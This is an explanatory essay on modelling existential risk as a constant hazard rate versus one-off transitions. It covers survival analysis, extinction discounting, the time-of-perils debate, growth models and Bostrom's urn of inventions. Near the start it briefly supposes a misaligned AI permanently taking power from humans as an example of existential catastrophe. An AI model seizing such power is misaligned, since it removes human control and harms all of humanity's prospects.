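# Existential Risk as One-Off Events Rather Than a Constant Hazard Rate

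## What a hazard rate is and what it assumes

An existential catastrophe is human extinction, or an equally complete and permanent loss of humanity's prospects. Economists and philosophers who include this danger in their calculations, for instance when deciding how much future benefits should count today, usually give it a hazard rate, which is the chance per unit of time that the catastrophe happens now, given that it has not happened yet. In the simplest models this chance is the same every year forever, and humanity's future resembles repeated tosses of a heavily weighted coin. Critics reply that such a catastrophe has no precedent from which to estimate a rate, that its chances in different years are not independent, and that much of the danger may come from a few one-off events.

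The definition is deliberately wider than extinction. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who gave the term its standard meaning in 2002, included any outcome that permanently and drastically curtails the potential of intelligent life from Earth. *The Paradox of Doom* (2025), an economics paper on extinction risk and discounting, gives an example without extinction, in which a misaligned artificial intelligence permanently takes power from humans but leaves them alive. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, also include a loss of welfare that is as complete and permanent as extinction. The important feature for the mathematics is that the event can happen at most once.

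### From a rate to a chance of survival

The tools come from survival analysis, the branch of statistics that deals with waiting times: how long until a patient dies, a machine fails or a single person marries. Rodríguez, in *Survival Models*, a set of lecture notes, starts from the survival function S(t), the probability that the event has not happened by time t. It begins at 1 and can only fall or stay level. Write f(t) for the probability density of the event at time t, as seen from the start. The hazard rate is then

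λ(t) = f(t) / S(t).

Dividing by S(t) makes the hazard apply only to those who have survived to time t. Few newborns will die at age 100, because few will live that long, but a person who has reached 100 has a high chance of dying within the year. In *Hazard functions*, Breheny plots the number of deaths and the hazard by age for the United States in 1960. The number of deaths peaks in old age and then drops because so few people are left, while the hazard keeps rising.

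Because f(t) is the speed at which S(t) falls, the hazard is also the rate at which the logarithm of S(t) falls. Adding up the hazard from the start to time t therefore recovers the survival function:

S(t) = exp(−∫₀ᵗ λ(u) du).

The integral of the hazard rate over a period is the cumulative risk. It is a sum of hazards and can exceed 1, so it is not a probability, but when it is small it nearly equals the probability that the event happens in that period.

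Suppose the hazard rate is a constant 0.1% a year. Over a century, the cumulative hazard is 0.001 × 100 = 0.1, so the chance of survival is e^(−0.1), or about 90.5%, and the chance of catastrophe is about 9.5%. This is less than 10% because a catastrophe can happen in a later year only if humanity has survived the earlier ones. Compounding a 99.9% annual chance of survival over 100 years also gives 90.5%, to one decimal place.

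With any constant rate λ, the formula becomes S(t) = e^(−λt), an exponential curve. The average waiting time is 1/λ. At 0.1% a year, that is 1,000 years, and the median is about 693 years. The expected remaining time doesn't depend on how long humanity has already lasted, so after 5,000 years at this rate it would still be 1,000 years. The chance of lasting 10,000 years at this rate is about 1 in 22,000, and the chance of lasting forever is zero at any constant rate above zero.

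A falling hazard rate can make long-run survival possible. Trammell and Aschenbrenner point out that this happens exactly when the cumulative risk over all future time is finite. If the hazard is 0.1% a year in the first century and halves in each century after that, the cumulative hazard never exceeds 0.2, and humanity has an 82% chance of never suffering the catastrophe. Survival analysis can handle events that may never happen. Rodríguez gives the example of marriage. Some people never marry, so the average age at marriage for the whole population is undefined, but the hazard and the survival function are still well defined.

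### Three assumptions in one coin

A constant-rate model, like the coin-toss picture, assumes that the rate is the same each year, that the years are independent, and that the modeller knows the rate. Writers often treat these assumptions as one, but any of them can fail while the others hold. Statisticians abbreviate the first two as "iid", for independent and identically distributed.

Human death rates are not constant. They rise with age in adulthood, which is why life insurers charge a 90-year-old more than a 20-year-old. According to NIST's *Exponential*, a page in the US standards agency's engineering handbook, the exponential is the only distribution with a constant failure rate. It fits the gaps between a Geiger counter's clicks, and it fits the failures of machine parts in middle life, after early faults have shown up and before wear sets in. The handbook also recommends approximating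 a changing rate by dividing time into short periods, each with its own constant rate. Assuming a constant rate over the next few years is therefore often harmless, but using the same rate across centuries needs an argument.

Whether it rains on one day is not independent of whether it rained the day before. Suppose decades of records have established that each day in a certain month has a 30% chance of rain. If the days were independent, the chance of a week without rain would be 0.7^7, or about 8%. In most places dry weeks are more common than that, because dry days come in runs.

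The chance of surviving two years always equals the chance of surviving the first times the chance of surviving the second *given* that one survived the first. This holds whether or not the years are independent. A modeller assumes independence when using, for the second year, the figure that would have applied whatever had happened in the first. Sandberg (2017), in *Survivorship curves and existential risk*, describes one way this assumption fails. A population still recovering from one disaster is vulnerable to smaller disasters than before, so trouble in one decade raises the danger in the next. Sandberg finds that over periods much longer than the recovery time, survival again follows an exponential curve, with a slightly higher hazard rate. But when disasters are strongly correlated, as they can be in human societies because past events affect them for a long time, the average curve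 can hide the bad cases that matter most.

The assumption that the rate is known fails for anyone who buys a used car. Suppose some cars on the lot break down often and others rarely, and each has its own fixed chance of breaking down in any month, regardless of its history. The buyer doesn't know which kind they bought. Each month without trouble is some evidence that the car is reliable, so a sensible owner worries less after five good years than on the day of the sale, even though the car's monthly chance of breaking down hasn't changed.

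The used car also helps to explain why people confuse the assumptions. The mechanic sees independent months with a constant rate, but the owner doesn't know the rate and has to learn about it from each month's outcome. The owner's expected chance of a breakdown therefore declines as good months go by, producing a downward-sloping hazard curve even though the underlying rate is constant. Statisticians use exchangeable models for this situation, in which the order of outcomes does not matter but each outcome provides information about the unknown rate.

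### A one-off event has a hazard function too

Hazard rates can represent an event that comes only once, as well as recurring dangers such as asteroid impacts. Survival analysis always concerns events that happen at most once to each subject, such as death, and any probability distribution over the date of such an event can be written as a hazard function. *The Statistical Compass* (Cui, 2026) states this as a theorem that every survival function has a corresponding cumulative hazard, and vice versa.

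If the danger is concentrated on one date, the hazard rate has a spike there. For every date that carries a lump of probability, Breheny's general formula multiplies the usual exponential by an extra factor, 1 minus the chance of the event. With a 9.5% chance of catastrophe on a single day 30 years from now, the survival function stays at 1 until that day, then drops to 0.905 and stays there. The original formula gives the same result if the spike is treated as an infinitely thin burst of hazard with an area of 0.1. If nobody knows the exact date, the spike spreads into a hump and the survival function falls gradually, but, as Sandberg notes, the total loss is the same. Risk that comes from passing from one condition to another is called transition risk or step risk. EA Forum's *State vs. step risk* credits Bostrom with distinguishing it from state risk, which grows with the time spent in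 a condition.

The table compares three hazard functions that agree exactly on the chance of catastrophe over the first century.

| Hazard function | Survive 10 years | Survive 100 years | Survive 200 years | Survive 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% a year for ever | 99.0% | 90.5% | 81.9% | 36.8% |
| 0.1% a year, halving each century | 99.0% | 90.5% | 86.1% | 81.9% |
| A single 9.5% chance in year 30 | 100% | 90.5% | 90.5% | 90.5% |

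Someone who knew only the figure for the century could not tell which row applied, and the rows differ enormously over a millennium. A forecaster could also make the opposite mistake by looking only at year 30 and treating its 9.5% risk as a constant annual rate, which would give humanity about a 1 in 22,000 chance of surviving a century.

The critics object to treating hazard rates as constant, independent and known, and to estimating them from past frequencies. These objections don't apply to the mathematics of hazards itself. Many people who use hazard rates have also dropped some of these assumptions. In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's first model, for example, the hazard depends on the level of technology and may rise and then fall.

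A hazard rate can express every possible opinion about the date of a catastrophe, so it doesn't help in choosing among them. Sepulveda-Jimenez estimated the probability that civilization collapses beyond recovery within 1,000 years, using three differently structured hazard models. All three used the same bound on natural risk and the same expert forecasts of extinction by 2100, but their median answers ranged from about 1% to about 49%. Sepulveda-Jimenez attributes nearly all of that spread to the choice of structure. The comparison probably overstates the disagreement, because the lowest figure comes from a "post-alignment" case, which seems to assume that humanity has already got past one of the main dangers. Even so, Sepulveda-Jimenez found that the spread across the models was wider than the range of uncertainty within a single model.

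### What the probability is a probability of

For a large population, S(t) is the fraction still alive, or still single, at time t. Humanity is a population of one, so its S(t) can't be read as a fraction of survivors. Sandberg's paper grew out of a suggestion that one could draw up a mortality table for the species, as actuaries do for individuals, and it concluded that nobody knows enough to make a sensible one.

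Estimates of the probability of existential catastrophe are mostly credences, which are degrees of belief expressed as probabilities. A physical frequency, by contrast, is the share of cases in which an event occurs over many trials, such as the proportion of radium atoms that decay in a year. For example, a tossed coin that has landed under someone's hand is already either heads or tails, but a person who hasn't looked can still reasonably have a credence of 50% in heads.

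A physical risk and a credence behave differently over time. Suppose a forecaster's credence in some catastrophe is 1% for the coming year. The forecaster might be confident that the world runs a physical risk of 1% every year, in which case the chance over a century is about 63%. Or the forecaster might have a 10% credence that the world is fragile and runs a risk of 10% a year, and a 90% credence that it runs no such risk. This also gives 1% for the coming year, but only about 10% for the century, because a fragile world would almost certainly suffer the catastrophe by then. Raising 0.99 to the hundredth power therefore gives the right chance of surviving the century only in the first case.

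Researchers can estimate a hazard rate from an outside view or an inside view. The outside view uses a set of past cases (the reference class) or an aggregate model, as when someone planning a new kitchen asks how long other people's kitchens took. The inside view uses the particular mechanism by which the event would come about, as when the planner adds up the days that the plumber, electrician and tiler will need. For human extinction, an outside view might start from the fossil record. Sandberg reports that in 1973 the biologist Leigh Van Valen found roughly exponential survival curves within families of organisms, as a constant rate would produce. In later work on foraminifera, a group of shelled single-celled sea creatures, a slowly rising hazard fits a little better than a constant one, increasing from 0.08 per million years for a species one million years old to 0.17 for one 40 million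 years old. An inside view of an engineered pandemic would consider who could make the pathogen, how it might get out and what would stop it.

The fossil figures are a reasonable guide to the natural dangers that any species faces. They are a much weaker guide to dangers that no earlier species could create, and choosing the right reference class for those is a separate problem. The type of evidence also doesn't determine whether the hazard is constant over time. For example, an astronomer who studies the mechanism of asteroid impacts can still arrive at a steady annual rate.

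People have taken four positions on these questions. Some model the risk as an annual rate, arguing that if a catastrophe could come in any year, planners need a yearly figure, even a rough one, to weigh it against other things. Others model one-off events, because they think most of the danger lies in particular periods that humanity goes through once, each with its own ways of going wrong. A third group keeps the annual rate but treats it as uncertain, assigning probabilities to its possible values and revising them as years pass without catastrophe. A fourth group holds that the evidence does not support any precise probability, and looks for ways to decide without one.

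## The case for modelling catastrophe as a rate

A government may have to choose between funding vaccine research and funding a telescope that looks for asteroids. The dangers differ in kind and timing, but annual rates put them in the same unit. If one threat has a 1 in 10,000 chance of ending humanity each year, the other has a 1 in a million chance, and the same amount of money would halve either risk, the government should spend it on the first. Modellers can find this comparison useful without believing that their rates are accurate or constant. Officials who decline to name a rate still have to set a budget, and leaving extinction out of the calculation has the same effect as setting its rate to zero.

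A rate also fits directly into the calculations economists use to weigh present against future welfare, and some of the results hold whatever the rate is.

### Extinction as a reason for discounting

Economists usually count a benefit for less the later it arrives. Their standard formula, which goes back to Frank Ramsey's work in the 1920s, is

r = δ + ηg.

Here r is the yearly discount on extra consumption, and g is the growth rate of consumption per person. The number η measures how quickly extra money loses its value as people get richer, so ηg is the part of the discount that applies because another dollar will mean less to wealthier descendants. The last term, δ, is a discount on welfare itself. If δ is above zero, a happy year in the distant future counts for less than an equally happy year now, however rich or poor the people are.

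Many economists and philosophers think it unfair to care less about people because they will be born later. But those people might never be born, and even someone who cares equally about every generation should take that into account. In *The Paradox of Doom*, the discount comes out of a simple sum. Let M be the chance of extinction in each period. The sum takes all the welfare up to each possible date of extinction, weights it by the chance that extinction comes on that date, and adds up the results. Collecting the terms leaves

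u(c₀) + (1 − M)u(c₁) + (1 − M)²u(c₂) + …,

where u(c₁) is welfare in period 1, and so on. Each period's welfare is multiplied by the chance that humanity is still there to enjoy it, which is the same as discounting at a rate of M. Individual deaths don't have this effect on a family that cares about its descendants as much as about itself, as long as each new generation replaces the old one. Nobody replaces a species.

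In the Stern Review, the British government's 2006 report on the economics of climate change, Nicholas Stern accepted only the risk of extinction as a reason for discounting welfare and put δ at 0.1% a year. At that rate, welfare a century from now counts for 90.5% as much as welfare today. William Nordhaus preferred a δ of 1.5% and Martin Weitzman 2%, as Ng notes in *Consumption tradeoff vs. catastrophes avoidance* (2010). Their rates reduce the weight on welfare a century away to about 22% and 14%. These can't be serious estimates of extinction risk, because they would imply that humanity has less than one chance in four of surviving the century.

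The economist Yew-Kwang Ng agreed with Stern about the reason for discounting but called 0.1% "VERY excessive" and argued for a rate below 0.01%. The difference is small over a century but large over millennia, since the chance of lasting 5,000 years is 0.7% at Stern's rate and 61% at 0.01%. Ng compared these odds with the record of *Homo sapiens*, which has already lasted hundreds of thousands of years, and of vertebrate species, which typically last 2 to 4 million. The Stern Review conceded that its rate would make humanity's survival so far remarkable.

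Ng's comparison rules out 0.1% as a yearly rate for the whole of human history. It counts almost as strongly against 0.01%, since at that rate the chance of lasting 300,000 years is about 1 in 10 trillion. Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite an estimate that puts the natural risk below 1 in 870,000 a year. The remaining disagreement is therefore about dangers people have created recently. Ng accepts that modern technology may have raised the risk, so the ceiling of 0.01% is a judgement about how well people will handle it. *Extinction risk and longtermism*, an online essay on the same dispute, treats Stern's 90% chance of surviving a century as plausible but the implied chance of surviving 10,000 years as much too low.

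Ng also pointed out that some investments change δ, an objection that matters more for policy. If planners take δ as given, a higher risk of extinction always makes them less willing to invest in the future. *The Paradox of Doom* concluded years later that the greater the threat, the weaker the incentive to prevent it. The owner of a house in bushfire country has less reason to redecorate the more likely the house is to burn down, but may have more reason to clear the brush around it. Similarly, the risk of an unavoidable asteroid strike is a reason to invest less in the future, but if greenhouse gas emissions could lead to extinction, that risk may be a reason to invest more in cutting them.

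The distinction makes a large difference to the calculations. In *Global Extinction and Animal Welfare* (2018), Ng calculates that at a consumption discount rate of 5%, an income of $10,000 a year for ever, starting 200 years from now, is worth only $11.56 today. An economist who considers only how rich people will be in 200 years will therefore pay almost nothing to help them. But the discount for their being richer doesn't apply to whether they exist at all, which Ng discounts only at the much smaller rate δ. In another of Ng's examples, environmental protection slows growth from 1.5% to 1.4% a year. After 300 years, people would be about 65 times as rich as today instead of 87 times, which is a small sacrifice if it makes them noticeably more likely to be born. In *Intergenerational equity under catastrophic climate change*, Méjean et al. added an explicit extinction risk to a model of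 climate and the economy, and found that this risk affected the best policy more than ordinary climate damage did.

A higher risk gives people more to prevent, but it also makes the future they would save less likely to last. Ng finds that either effect can be larger, though the two cancel exactly in the simplest model of the value of the future.

### A gain that does not depend on the rate

The philosopher Toby Ord's *Modelling the value of existential risk reduction* (2014) presents this as a natural model on which reducing the risk has large but not overwhelming value. Adamczewski (2017) developed a similar model in *The expected value of the long-term future*, and Thorstad (2022) used both models in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* to argue against some of the strongest claims for preventing extinction.

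Suppose every century of human life is worth the same amount, v, and carries the same risk of extinction, r. A century counts only if humanity gets through it, so the present century contributes v(1 − r), the next one v(1 − r)², and so on. The expected value of the whole future is

W = v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r)/r.

With a risk of 20% per century, the future is worth four centuries. With a risk of 0.1%, it is worth 999.

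Now suppose somebody removes all the risk from the present century and leaves later centuries unchanged. Humanity is then certain to get this century, worth v, and ends it with the same prospects it had at the start, worth W. The total rises from W to v + W, so the gain is v, whatever r is.

Partial reductions work the same way. Surviving this century is worth v for the century itself plus W for what comes after, a total of v/r. Cutting this century's risk by a fraction f raises the chance of survival by fr. The gain is fr × v/r = fv, which does not depend on r. The table shows the result of halving this century's risk.

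| Risk per century | Value secured by surviving this century | Rise in the chance of survival | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 5v | 10 points | 0.5v |
| 2% | 50v | 1 point | 0.5v |
| 0.2% | 500v | 0.1 points | 0.5v |

People who think the risk is high usually conclude that reducing it should be a higher priority. Thorstad points out that this doesn't follow on the simple model. For equal absolute reductions, a higher risk is a reason to give reduction a lower priority. Cutting the risk by a tenth of a percentage point is worth half a century if the risk was 0.2%, but only a two-hundredth of a century if it was 20%, because a world that dangerous will probably end soon anyway.

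The simple model also limits the value of making the present century safer. On this model, cutting this century's risk by a trillionth is worth a trillionth of a century of human life, and Thorstad suggests that lifting several people out of poverty might do more good. Some philosophers argue instead that even a tiny reduction in extinction risk outweighs any ordinary good deed, because the future could contain so many people.

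Thorstad then tests the conclusion by relaxing the assumptions. If the Nth century is worth N times as much as the present one, removing a tenth of this century's risk is worth 50v when the risk is 0.2% but only 0.5v when it is 20%. If value grows with the square of N, the gains are 49,950v and 4.5v. So faster growth can produce astronomical values, but mainly for people who think the risk is low. Reducing the risk in every future century doesn't add much value for pessimists either. At 20% per century, permanently cutting the risk by a tenth is worth five-ninths of a century, and permanently cutting it by nine-tenths is worth only 45 centuries.

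Thorstad concludes that pessimism about the risk can support an astronomical value for reducing it only if the danger is temporary and soon falls to a very low level, which Thorstad doubts. In *High risk low reward*, a later presentation of the argument, Thorstad writes that reducing the risk may still be valuable. A full century of life for billions of people is an immense benefit by the standards of any public budget. Thorstad also lists a reduced need for controversial kinds of discounting among the argument's consequences. If a constant hazard already keeps the distant future from overwhelming every other concern, economists have less reason to also discount that future out of impatience.

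This result appeals to those who favour rates because they can use it without settling the dispute between Stern and Ng. But it holds only if the risk is the same in every century. If later centuries are safer, humanity's prospects are better at the end of this century than at the start, and removing this century's risk gains more than v. Much therefore depends on whether and why the rate will fall.

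### A rate that depends on technology

In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's first model, the hazard rate λ(A) is a function of the level of technology, A. They assume that technology keeps rising without limit and that the hazard is always above zero, but the hazard can otherwise rise and fall in any way as technology advances. A given level of technology might include both the ability to engineer dangerous pathogens and the ability to make vaccines quickly, and λ(A) is the net result. They then ask what happens to the total danger if all technology advances faster.

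Since technology passes through each level exactly once, one can calculate cumulative risk level by level instead of year by year. The time that humanity spends on a small step in technology, dA, is the size of the step divided by the speed of progress, which they write as Ȧ. So

∫ λ(A) dt = ∫ [λ(A)/Ȧ] dA.

The left side runs over all future time, and the right side over all future levels of technology. On the right, the speed of progress appears only in the denominator, so faster progress through any range of technology reduces the total danger. Similarly, a driver who has to take a road below a crumbling cliff is safer spending less time on it.

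Suppose one range of technology levels carries a hazard of 0.2% a year and humanity takes 50 years to get through it. This adds 0.1 to the cumulative hazard and leaves a 90.5% chance of survival. At twice the speed, the passage takes 25 years and the chance rises to 95.1%. If the dangerous range still lies ahead, faster progress reaches it sooner, so people living through the acceleration would see yearly risk rise even though total risk had fallen.

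This result doesn't depend on the size of the hazard or the shape of its curve. If cumulative risk is finite, acceleration lowers it. If it is infinite, catastrophe is certain in the long run with or without a temporary acceleration, though a permanent one might make the total finite. Stopping progress would freeze the hazard at some level above zero, which makes catastrophe certain eventually. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine a disaster that sends the world back to 1924. The yearly risk might be much lower than today's, but humanity would have to go through the invention of nuclear weapons and the standoffs that followed again, and if this history repeated enough times, it would presumably end in catastrophe.

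The argument holds only if everything that affects the hazard speeds up together. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give a counterexample in which some safeguards improve at a pace that doesn't depend on how fast technology advances. Dangerous technology can then outpace these safeguards, and an acceleration can reduce the chance of long-run survival from above zero to zero. A country would face this problem if it sped up pathogen research while its public health agencies improved at their usual pace. The argument also covers only state risk, here the danger of being at a given level of technology. Trammell and Aschenbrenner treat transition risk separately and find that speed can then help or hurt. The abstract of their December 2025 version concludes more cautiously that the growth rate that minimizes risk is typically above zero and may easily be high.

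So far, nothing in the model gives a reason to expect safety at the end of the road. Trammell and Aschenbrenner find one in wealth. In their second model, a planner decides how much of the consumption that technology makes possible people should actually enjoy, and how much they should give up for safety, for example by banning a dangerous process or paying for pandemic detection. If x is the share they consume, the hazard rate is

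λ = λ₀A^α x^β, with β > α > 0 and β > 1,

where λ₀ is a constant. Better technology always raises the hazard directly, while giving up consumption lowers it. The condition β > α means that if people kept their consumption fixed and put all the proceeds of growth into safety, the hazard would fall.

In a poor society, extra consumption is worth a great deal and the future relatively little, so the planner sets x at 1 and the hazard rises with technology. As people get richer, they value another dollar of consumption less and survival more. Eventually the planner starts to trade consumption for safety, and the hazard later begins to fall. Trammell and Aschenbrenner call this rise and fall an "existential risk Kuznets curve", after the economist Simon Kuznets, who proposed that inequality first rises and then falls as countries develop.

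Whether the hazard falls fast enough depends on η, the number in Ramsey's formula that measures how quickly the value of extra consumption falls as consumption rises. If η is above 1, there is a limit to how good consumption alone can make life. Extra consumption adds less and less while the value of survival stays high, so the planner keeps spending on safety and the hazard falls exponentially. Cumulative risk is then finite, and humanity has a chance of surviving indefinitely. If η is exactly 1, the value Stern used, the hazard falls only in proportion to 1/t. Cumulative risk then grows without limit, so catastrophe is eventually certain. If η is below 1, the hazard levels off above zero. Economists normally estimate η from people's attitudes to income and risk, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite several studies in support of a value above 1.

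Their worked example has an η of 1.5 and 2% annual growth in technology. They start in 1949, when a nuclear war between superpowers first became possible, and set today's hazard at about 0.1% a year. The hazard keeps rising for roughly 25 more years and then declines. From today onward, the chance of never suffering the catastrophe is about 65%, whereas a constant rate of 0.1% a year would make it zero.

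They then suppose that technology jumps ahead by ten years' progress, or about 22%. Humanity skips the next decade's cumulative risk of about 0.011 and otherwise follows the same path ten years early, so its chance of long-run survival rises by about 0.7 percentage points.

The 65% should not be read as a forecast. The hazard in the example varies over time and wasn't estimated from frequencies. Trammell and Aschenbrenner chose 0.1% to match Stern's figure, and chose some of the other numbers to make the graph clear. The example also depends on a planner who behaves much better than most governments. Under their formulas, technology in the distant future raises possible consumption by 2% a year, but people let their actual consumption grow by only 0.8% and give up the rest for safety. Before the turning point, the planner spends nothing on safety, which Trammell and Aschenbrenner call potentially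 unappealing and attribute to the simple form of the hazard function.

The model ties the future rate to causes that people can debate. According to a *Summary* of Thorstad's work, he objected that risk came from consumption in an earlier version by Aschenbrenner, while the most worrying risks plausibly come from technology. In the later model, technology raises the hazard directly, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner think this version withstands the criticism.

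### Choosing among several catastrophes

One overall hazard rate does little to help a government decide which threats to tackle. In *Averting Catastrophes*, Martin and Pindyck (2014) give each threat its own rate. In their model, nuclear terrorism, a deadly virus and other disasters occur independently and at random, each with a known average frequency, and each occurrence permanently cuts consumption by some fraction. They then calculate the largest share of consumption that society would permanently give up to be free of a threat.

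Knowing a disaster's average rate lets us calculate how much society would be willing to pay to prevent it. For a disaster that strikes every 50 years on average and destroys an average of a quarter of consumption, Martin and Pindyck's formula for one common pattern of losses gives a willingness to pay of 25% of all consumption. This assumes that η is 2 and that growth and the discount rate on welfare are both 2% a year. If the disaster strikes only once a century on average, the figure is 12.5%.

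Martin and Pindyck show that it can be a mistake to approve every project that costs less than society is willing to pay for it, as an ordinary cost-benefit test would. In one of their examples, society would pay 60% of its consumption to avert a first catastrophe and 20% to avert a second. Averting them would cost 20% and 10%, so each project passes the test alone. With η at 3, however, society should avert only the first.

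To see why, they convert the figures from shares of consumption into units of welfare. If w is the willingness to pay and τ is the cost, the benefit becomes B = (1 − w)^(1−η) − 1 and the cost becomes K = (1 − τ)^(1−η) − 1. In these units, the benefits of different projects add up, but the costs multiply. The best set of projects has the highest ratio of 1 plus the sum of the B's to the product of the (1 + K)'s. In the example, the ratios are as follows.

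| Catastrophes averted | 1 + benefits | Product of costs | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Second only | 1.56 | 1.23 | 1.27 |
| Both | 6.81 | 1.93 | 3.53 |
| First only | 6.25 | 1.56 | 4.00 |

People would pay 20% for protection against the second catastrophe when the first might also strike, because they can expect to be poorer and any further loss would hurt them more. Once they have averted the first, the second is less frightening. They have also given up a fifth of their consumption, so another 10% is harder to bear. They would then pay only about 4% of what they have left to avert the second.

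Martin and Pindyck describe a case with three threats in which the first is by far the best one to avert if society can avert only one, but the best policy is to avert the other two and leave the first alone. Many small threats can cause the same problem. Suppose there is a long list of identical threats, and averting each one costs 1.5% of consumption and is worth 2%. Society should avert about 17 of them if η is 2, but only six if η is 4. The ordinary test works only when the projects together are small compared with the economy.

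Most of the disasters in this model aren't existential catastrophes, because they can recur and people recover enough to go on consuming. Martin and Pindyck deal with single events in an appendix. Trammell and Aschenbrenner also note that a society in Martin and Pindyck's model doesn't become willing to spend a larger share of its income on safety as it grows richer. But the lesson about costs still applies to extinction risks, because taxes compound regardless of what they fund. A government that judged asteroids, pandemics and nuclear war one at a time could approve three programmes that it should not run together.

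To avoid that, it would need a rate for each threat and estimates of the damage and the cost of prevention. Martin and Pindyck treat the rates as known when developing their theory. When they turn to real threats, they find a very limited literature and admit that estimating the likelihood of nuclear terrorism or a "mega-virus" is "no easy matter".

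## The case for treating catastrophe as a one-off event

A yearly rate suits a danger that is always there. An asteroid could hit the Earth in any year. As noted on the EA Forum, a collision by 2030 is therefore more likely than one by 2029, because there is one more year in which it could happen. The first nuclear test, in July 1945, instead posed a danger that humanity faced only once, whatever its probability. Some physicists on the Manhattan Project had worried that the explosion might set fire to the atmosphere. They calculated that it would not, and the test proved them right.

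The asteroid is a state risk and the test was a transition (or step) risk, a distinction Bostrom drew in *Superintelligence* (2014). The main practical difference is that a state risk gives people a reason to act soon, because each year of waiting adds a year of exposure, while a transition risk gives no general reason to hurry or to wait. If a bridge might collapse under a lorry, crossing tomorrow is as dangerous as crossing today, unless someone is repairing the bridge or it is rusting.

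### One cut in the odds of survival

In *Survivorship curves and existential risk*, Sandberg treats a transition as a spike in hazard that multiplies the chance of survival once by a fixed factor. If the chance of catastrophe is 20%, the factor is 0.8.

To combine state and transition risks, multiply the chances of surviving each. Suppose humanity faces a state risk of 0.1% a year and will go through one transition this century that carries a 20% risk. Its chance of surviving the century is 0.905 × 0.8, or about 72%, whether the transition comes in year 5 or year 95. On a graph with a logarithmic scale for survival, the state risk is a steady downward slope and the transition is a vertical drop, and moving the drop left or right doesn't change where the line ends.

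The date can still matter for other reasons. Postponing the transition gives people more time before they have to face it, so Sandberg suggests that they may want to put it off indefinitely if it doesn't make life any safer afterwards. If it would reduce the state risk, they should want it early, as long as hurrying doesn't make it more dangerous. Suppose the transition carries a 20% risk and would end a state risk of 0.1% a year. Humanity would have about a 9.5% chance of not surviving a century's wait, so waiting improves the overall odds only if it brings the transition's own risk below about 11.6%.

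### The time of perils

Suppose the risk of existential catastrophe this century is 20%. If every later century carries the same risk, humanity has about an 11% chance of surviving ten centuries, because 0.8^10 is about 0.107. If humanity faces the risk only once and is then safe, the chance is 80%.

The two models differ even more on the value of removing this century's risk. In the simple model with a constant risk, the gain is v, the value of one century of human life. Suppose instead that the danger comes only this century and 10,000 safe centuries follow. Surviving this century then secures 10,001v, so removing a 20% chance of losing it is worth about 2,000v.

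Treating catastrophe as a one-off event is the main reply to Thorstad's argument that a high risk doesn't make reducing it astronomically valuable. Its proponents usually say that humanity is in a "time of perils", an idea that *High risk low reward* traces to the astronomer Carl Sagan. Sagan imagined many planets on which a species discovers science, quickly acquires the means to destroy itself, and then either learns to limit what it does or perishes. Thorstad accepts that a time of perils could make reducing risk astronomically valuable, and builds a model to find the conditions under which it would.

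In the model, the risk is r per century for N centuries, counting this one, and then drops to a lower level for ever. Write V for the value of a future at that lower level. Cutting this century's risk by a fraction f gains

fv[1 − (1 − r)^N] + fr(1 − r)^(N−1)V.

The first term covers the dangerous centuries and can never exceed v. The second is the extra chance of reaching safety multiplied by the value of being safe. It contains the factor (1 − r)^(N−1) because humanity must still survive the other dangerous centuries after this one. Thorstad calculates the value of cutting this century's risk by a tenth, starting from 20%.

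| Later risk per century | 2 dangerous centuries | 5 | 10 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6v | 0.9v | 0.4v | 0.1v |
| 0.1% | 16v | 8.3v | 2.8v | 0.4v |
| 0.01% | 160v | 82v | 26.9v | 3v |

Reducing the risk has large value only when the danger is short and the safety afterwards is nearly complete. Thorstad compares two people who each face a 20% chance of dying every day, one for a weekend and the other for a year. Both can expect a long and happy life if they survive to the end. The first should spend a great deal on getting through Saturday, but the second will almost certainly die whatever they do and might as well enjoy the time they have.

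### Why the danger would end

Thorstad thinks that nobody has given good enough reasons to expect the highest-value corner of that table. Pessimists say the risk is high because people have invented technologies of unprecedented destructive power. The same reasoning suggests that the risk will rise, since later technologies will probably be more powerful still. To conclude that it will fall, a pessimist needs a further argument that people will learn to manage what they invent. The risk would also have to fall by a factor of 200, from 20% per century to 0.1%.

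Sagan and Ord hope that humanity will become wiser. Thorstad finds this too vague to support a fall in risk of that size, and tries to make it more precise by considering particular virtues. If the world's countries acted as one, they would care about the safety of all people, not only their own citizens. But several countries already contain at least 5% of the world's population. Uniting them with everybody else would multiply the number of people they act for by at most 20, so it could make preventing extinction at most 20 times as important to them. The possible gains from patience are limited too. Some governments have appointed commissioners to speak for future generations, but voters would probably reject a government much more patient than they are.

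Aschenbrenner's argument from wealth is more promising, and Thorstad calls an early version of it one of the best available. But spending more on safety doesn't always reduce risk. A country that learned to deflect asteroids away from the Earth could also deflect them towards it, so some people who worry about extinction oppose developing the technology. Protection against extinction also benefits every country, so each has an incentive to let the others pay for it. Thorstad leaves aside the possibility that advanced AI could end the danger, for instance by putting civilization under a single authority able to manage the risks.

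These objections put the burden of proof on anyone who infers a safe future from a dangerous present, but they don't show that the danger will continue. I expect most supporters of the one-off view to accept that burden.

### The urn of inventions

Even if each dangerous transition happens only once, there may be many of them. If humanity goes through a new transition every century, each with a 20% risk of catastrophe, it has an 11% chance of surviving ten centuries, the same as under a constant risk of 20% per century. Applying the one-off view therefore requires some idea of how many transitions are left.

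Bostrom compares human creativity to drawing balls from an urn, both in *How vulnerable is the world?*, written with van der Merwe, and in his paper *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*. Each ball is a possible idea, discovery or invention. Most of the balls drawn so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and the others have been shades of grey. Nobody has yet drawn a black ball, a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. People can't put a ball back, because they can't uninvent things.

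In the urn model, the risk depends on the number of draws rather than on the number of years, as it would with a yearly rate. If each draw has a 0.2% chance of being black, the chance of surviving 100 draws is about 82%, whether they take 50 years or 500. If draws continue at a steady pace forever, the urn produces a constant yearly hazard. If the urn is nearly empty, or people stop drawing, the danger ends. The model leaves out how inventions affect each other. A new vaccine can turn what would have been a black ball into a grey one, so the order of the draws can matter as well as their number.

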